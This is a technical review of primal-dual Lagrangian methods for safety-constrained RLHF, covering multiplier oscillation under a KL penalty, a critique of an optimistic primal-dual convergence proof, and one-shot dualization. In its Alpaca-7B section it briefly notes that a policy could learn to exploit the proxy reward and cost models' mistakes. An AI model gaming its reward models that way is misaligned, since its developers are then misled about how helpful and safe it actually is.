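This keeps μ positive without a cut-off. For small steps, μ changes by about ημ²(v1 − θ), so a multiplier of 0.1 changes a hundred times more slowly than a multiplier of 1. If the model stays safe for a long time, μ can fall so low that the penalty is slow to return.

### What the KL penalty does to the cycle

A response does not affect the next prompt, so the occupancy measure is just the frequency of each prompt times the probability of each response. Reward and cost are then linear in the policy itself, and the KL term curves upwards. If the policy is a free table of probabilities, the Lagrangian has a single best response to every multiplier:

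π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − μc(x, y))/β)

where r and c are the two models' scores. This is the entropy-regularised best response from dual descent, with a pull towards π_ref instead of towards equal probabilities. The difference is that RPG-PD's entropy bonus moves the solution away from the one the designer asked for, whereas the KL penalty is part of what the developer asks for.

The curvature also undermines the argument that plain gradient steps must circle. *Linear Convergence of the Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems* (Du and Hu, 2018) proves that simultaneous GDA converges even if only one side has curvature, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per step. This requires that the steps are small enough and that every direction of the flat side affects the curved side through the term that couples them. Here the multipliers are the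 flat side, so the second condition excludes redundant constraints. The proof compares each step with an imaginary step on the problem that remains when the curved side is set to its best response, because that problem also has curvature.

The theorem does not exactly cover language models. It assumes that the variables are unbounded and that gradients change at a limited rate, but a multiplier must stay non-negative, and the slope of the KL term changes arbitrarily fast as a probability approaches zero. The same reasoning still applies near a solution where every response has nonzero probability and every constraint binds.

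*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, February 2026) motivates its optimistic method with the game xy. This game cannot support the paper's inference that plain methods may fail even with the KL penalty, because xy has no curvature in either variable.

The paper's toy problem is a better test. It has one prompt and two responses. In the notation used here, the risky response has reward 1 and cost 1, and the other has reward 0 and cost 0. The cost limit is 0.3, π_ref chooses the risky response 30 per cent of the time, and β is 0.05. The solution is π_ref itself, with μ = 1. The problem is the two-armed bandit of Lu and colleagues with a KL penalty added. Li and colleagues set both step sizes to 0.6 and found that the optimistic method converged, while the standard one kept oscillating.

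Whether the standard method fails depends on the order of the updates and the size of the multiplier's step. The table gives the calculated change per round in the distance from the solution, for a policy and multiplier already close to it. The policy step is 0.6 in every row except the last, which has no policy step size.

| Update | Multiplier step 0.1 | Multiplier step 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, both sides at once | shrinks 0.9% | grows 2.3% |
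| Plain, policy first | shrinks 1.5% | shrinks 1.5% |
| Optimistic, both sides | shrinks 2.2% | shrinks 5.8% |
| Full best response before each multiplier step | shrinks 42% | grows 52% |

With simultaneous updates, the policy and the multiplier spiral inwards if the multiplier's step is below β/0.21, or about 0.24, where 0.21 = 0.3 × 0.7 is the variance of the cost under π_ref. For a table with many prompts and responses, this variance is replaced by the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The multiplier's step therefore needs to be smaller when the KL penalty is weaker or the cost varies more.

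The failure that Li and colleagues report fits the first row. Dai and colleagues update the policy and multiplier in turn, as in the second row, so the toy result is not evidence that their method oscillates. However, PPO usually takes many policy steps on each batch, which moves training towards the last row, where a multiplier step of 0.6 is again too large. Optimism has a clear advantage in the toy problem, since at that step size it reduces the distance tenfold in about 39 rounds, compared with about 150 for plain alternating updates.

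### The optimistic algorithm

Li and colleagues use a form of past extra-gradient, which Moskovitz and colleagues also tried on the two-state problem. Each round starts with trial updates to the policy and the multiplier, each based on the other's trial value from the previous round. The actual updates are then based on the new trial values.

With one constraint and a policy stored as a table of probabilities, each policy step multiplies three factors and rescales the product to sum to 1. The factors are the current policy raised to the power 1 − αβ, π_ref raised to the power αβ, and exp(α(r − μc)), where α is the step size. The version for neural networks uses natural policy gradient steps instead.

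That version saves some work by computing the policy's gradient only at the real policy. The gradient is linear in μ, so a program can compute the reward, cost and KL parts once and combine them with two different multipliers. It still has to generate a second set of responses from the trial policy to measure that policy's cost, and generation is slow for a large model.

### What the theorem proves

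The theorem for free distributions assumes the Slater condition, bounded rewards and a π_ref that gives every allowed response a positive probability. According to the theorem, the sum of the KL divergence from the solution to the current policy and the squared error of the multipliers then shrinks by a constant factor each round. For one constraint and scores of absolute value at most R, this factor is at least 3R/(3R + β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, a tenfold reduction would take about 140 rounds at best.

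The printed proof does not establish this rate. One lemma gives a lower bound on the square of a sum, and with the constants that the proof chooses it claims that

(a + b + c)² ≥ a²/4 − b²/12 + c²/9

for all a, b and c. If a = 1, b = 0 and c = −1, the left side is zero and the right side is 13/36. The derivation multiplies an inequality by a negative number without reversing it, and every other choice of constants in the range that the proof allows fails in the same way. The counterexample corresponds to a multiplier that stands still away from its optimal value, which is the case that a proof of convergence most needs to exclude.

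A different proof could not establish the full theorem, because the theorem has no condition that excludes redundant constraints. Suppose a developer enters the same harm limit twice. Any two nonnegative multipliers that sum to μ* then give a saddle point. The argument would apply to every such pair, which would require the multipliers to approach all of them at once, and that is impossible. Du and Hu's condition on the coupling rules out such duplicates.

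A weaker result survives. Before the faulty step, the proof derives an inequality that involves the KL divergence to the solution, the multipliers' squared error and two terms for the latest prediction errors. Call their weighted sum V. With the paper's step sizes,

V_{t+1} ≤ V_t − β KL(π*‖π_{t+1})

V is never negative, so the KL divergences over all future rounds add up to at most V_1/β and must tend to zero. The current policy therefore converges to the solution, even with duplicate constraints. The inequality gives no convergence rate for the last iterate, and it does not establish convergence when β = 0.

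#### Policies with parameters

Li and colleagues claim that a neural policy converges to a neighbourhood of the solution at the same rate. The size of the neighbourhood depends on ε, the average error of each parameter update, and on p_min, the smallest probability that any allowed response can have. The error term contains both √(ε/p_min) and ε/p_min², and the bound multiplies this term by about 6R/β for one constraint.

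This bound is too loose to be useful, even with only two possible responses. If R = 1, β = 0.05, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, penalised rewards are at most 2, and log-probabilities change no faster than the parameters, the bound allows an error of about 197, although the KL divergence between two such policies cannot exceed 2.3. The bound is far looser for a language model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, which puts p_min below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰.

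The proof also treats the set of policies that the network can represent as convex. The paper assumes only that the set of parameters is convex, and averaging two sets of weights does not average the policies. Li and colleagues write that larger batches can make ε arbitrarily small, but a larger batch removes only sampling error, not the difference between a natural gradient step and the exact policy update analysed in the proof. Because of these problems and the faulty lemma, which the claim for neural policies also uses, the proved result covers tables of probabilities and not language models.

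### The run on Alpaca-7B

Li and colleagues also trained a language model, a reproduction of the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca. They used the reward and cost models released with *Safe RLHF* and a preference dataset with about 27,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both the policy and the value network, and the multiplier's step size was 0.5. They chose these large steps to make the standard method unstable.

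At these settings, the optimistic version reached policies that met the safety constraint and earned competitive rewards, while the standard version ended up less safe. On the test, the optimistic version scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. The paper presents these results as plots.

Li and colleagues used an ordinary PPO update for the policy and applied the optimistic gradient only to log μ, so the algorithm in this run differs from the one in the theorem. Their multiplier update is proportional-integral control with equal gains on a logarithmic scale, much like the one-sided updates that Stooke and colleagues tested on robots. It has a good chance of working here because the KL penalty and the proportional gain both add friction in the spring equation for the two-state problem.

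The run therefore suggests that an optimistic multiplier can work at step sizes where an ordinary one does badly. It does not test optimistic updates to both the policy and the multiplier, and without runs at smaller step sizes, it does not show whether optimism is needed when the standard method is well tuned. Human ratings would also be a better check than the test scores, which come from the same kind of proxy models that guided training, so a policy that had learned to exploit those models' mistakes would still score well.

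*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also records a multiplier during language model training, but trains directly on preference data instead of using PPO. The multiplier rose while the model was over its cost limit and fell once the cost had dropped below it. Any working multiplier would rise and fall this way, and the run was too short to reveal a cycle. It lasted only 20 steps, with 16 examples each, and started from a model already trained at a fixed multiplier of 2.

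### Solving for the multiplier first

The closed formula for the best response offers a way to avoid the two-sided loop. Substituting it into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the multiplier alone:

D(μ) = −β E_x[log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp((r − μc)/β)] − μθ

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues first find the multiplier that maximises this function, then train the language model once with that multiplier fixed. They state the dual equivalently as a convex function to minimise. The sum over responses is an average under π_ref, so they can estimate it from responses the starting model has already written, without training the model.

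Training at a fixed multiplier μ works in principle here, because the KL penalty breaks ties between policies as entropy does in dual descent. The result can still be sensitive to errors in μ. In the toy problem of Li, Ju and Shroff, the risky response's share is 30 per cent at μ = 1, but 54 per cent at μ = 0.95 and 14 per cent at μ = 1.05.

D is also hard to estimate when β is small, because a few responses with high scores dominate the average. Suppose the penalised scores r − μc of the starting model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation equals β, the estimate is about as accurate as a plain average over 37 per cent of the responses. If the standard deviation is three times β, the equivalent share falls to about one response in 8,000.

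Another weakness is that the second stage has no feedback. Li and colleagues object that a neural network may be unable to reach the policy in the formula. If the trained model is then more harmful than the formula predicts, the penalty stays the same because the multiplier is fixed, whereas a two-sided loop would measure the actual harmfulness and raise the penalty. The methods that Li and colleagues call multi-shot keep this feedback by using dual descent, but they require repeated training.

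Other recent work changes the penalty or the constraint. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost when the model writes its response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes *Safe RLHF* for giving no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence constraint. Getting the multiplier to settle would not provide that guarantee, because the cost would still be estimated from a finite set of prompts.

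### What carries over from robot tasks

The evidence for using optimistic updates for both the policy and the multiplier in language model training comes from work on tabular policies and from the robot experiments of Moskovitz and colleagues. The trust region in those experiments moves with the policy, so it does not change the solution or add lasting curvature. Because a penalty for moving away from a fixed π_ref does add lasting curvature, oscillation may be weaker in a language model than in the robot tasks, especially when β is large, and optimistic updates would then have less to correct.

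Measured costs are also likely to be noisier. One batch may contain many dangerous prompts and the next only a few, so the average cost changes even if the model does not, and an optimistic multiplier amplifies that change. For the policy, *ReLOAD*'s stored copy of the value network would reduce the problem. But for a network with seven billion parameters, the copy would take another 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and running it on every batch would take extra time.
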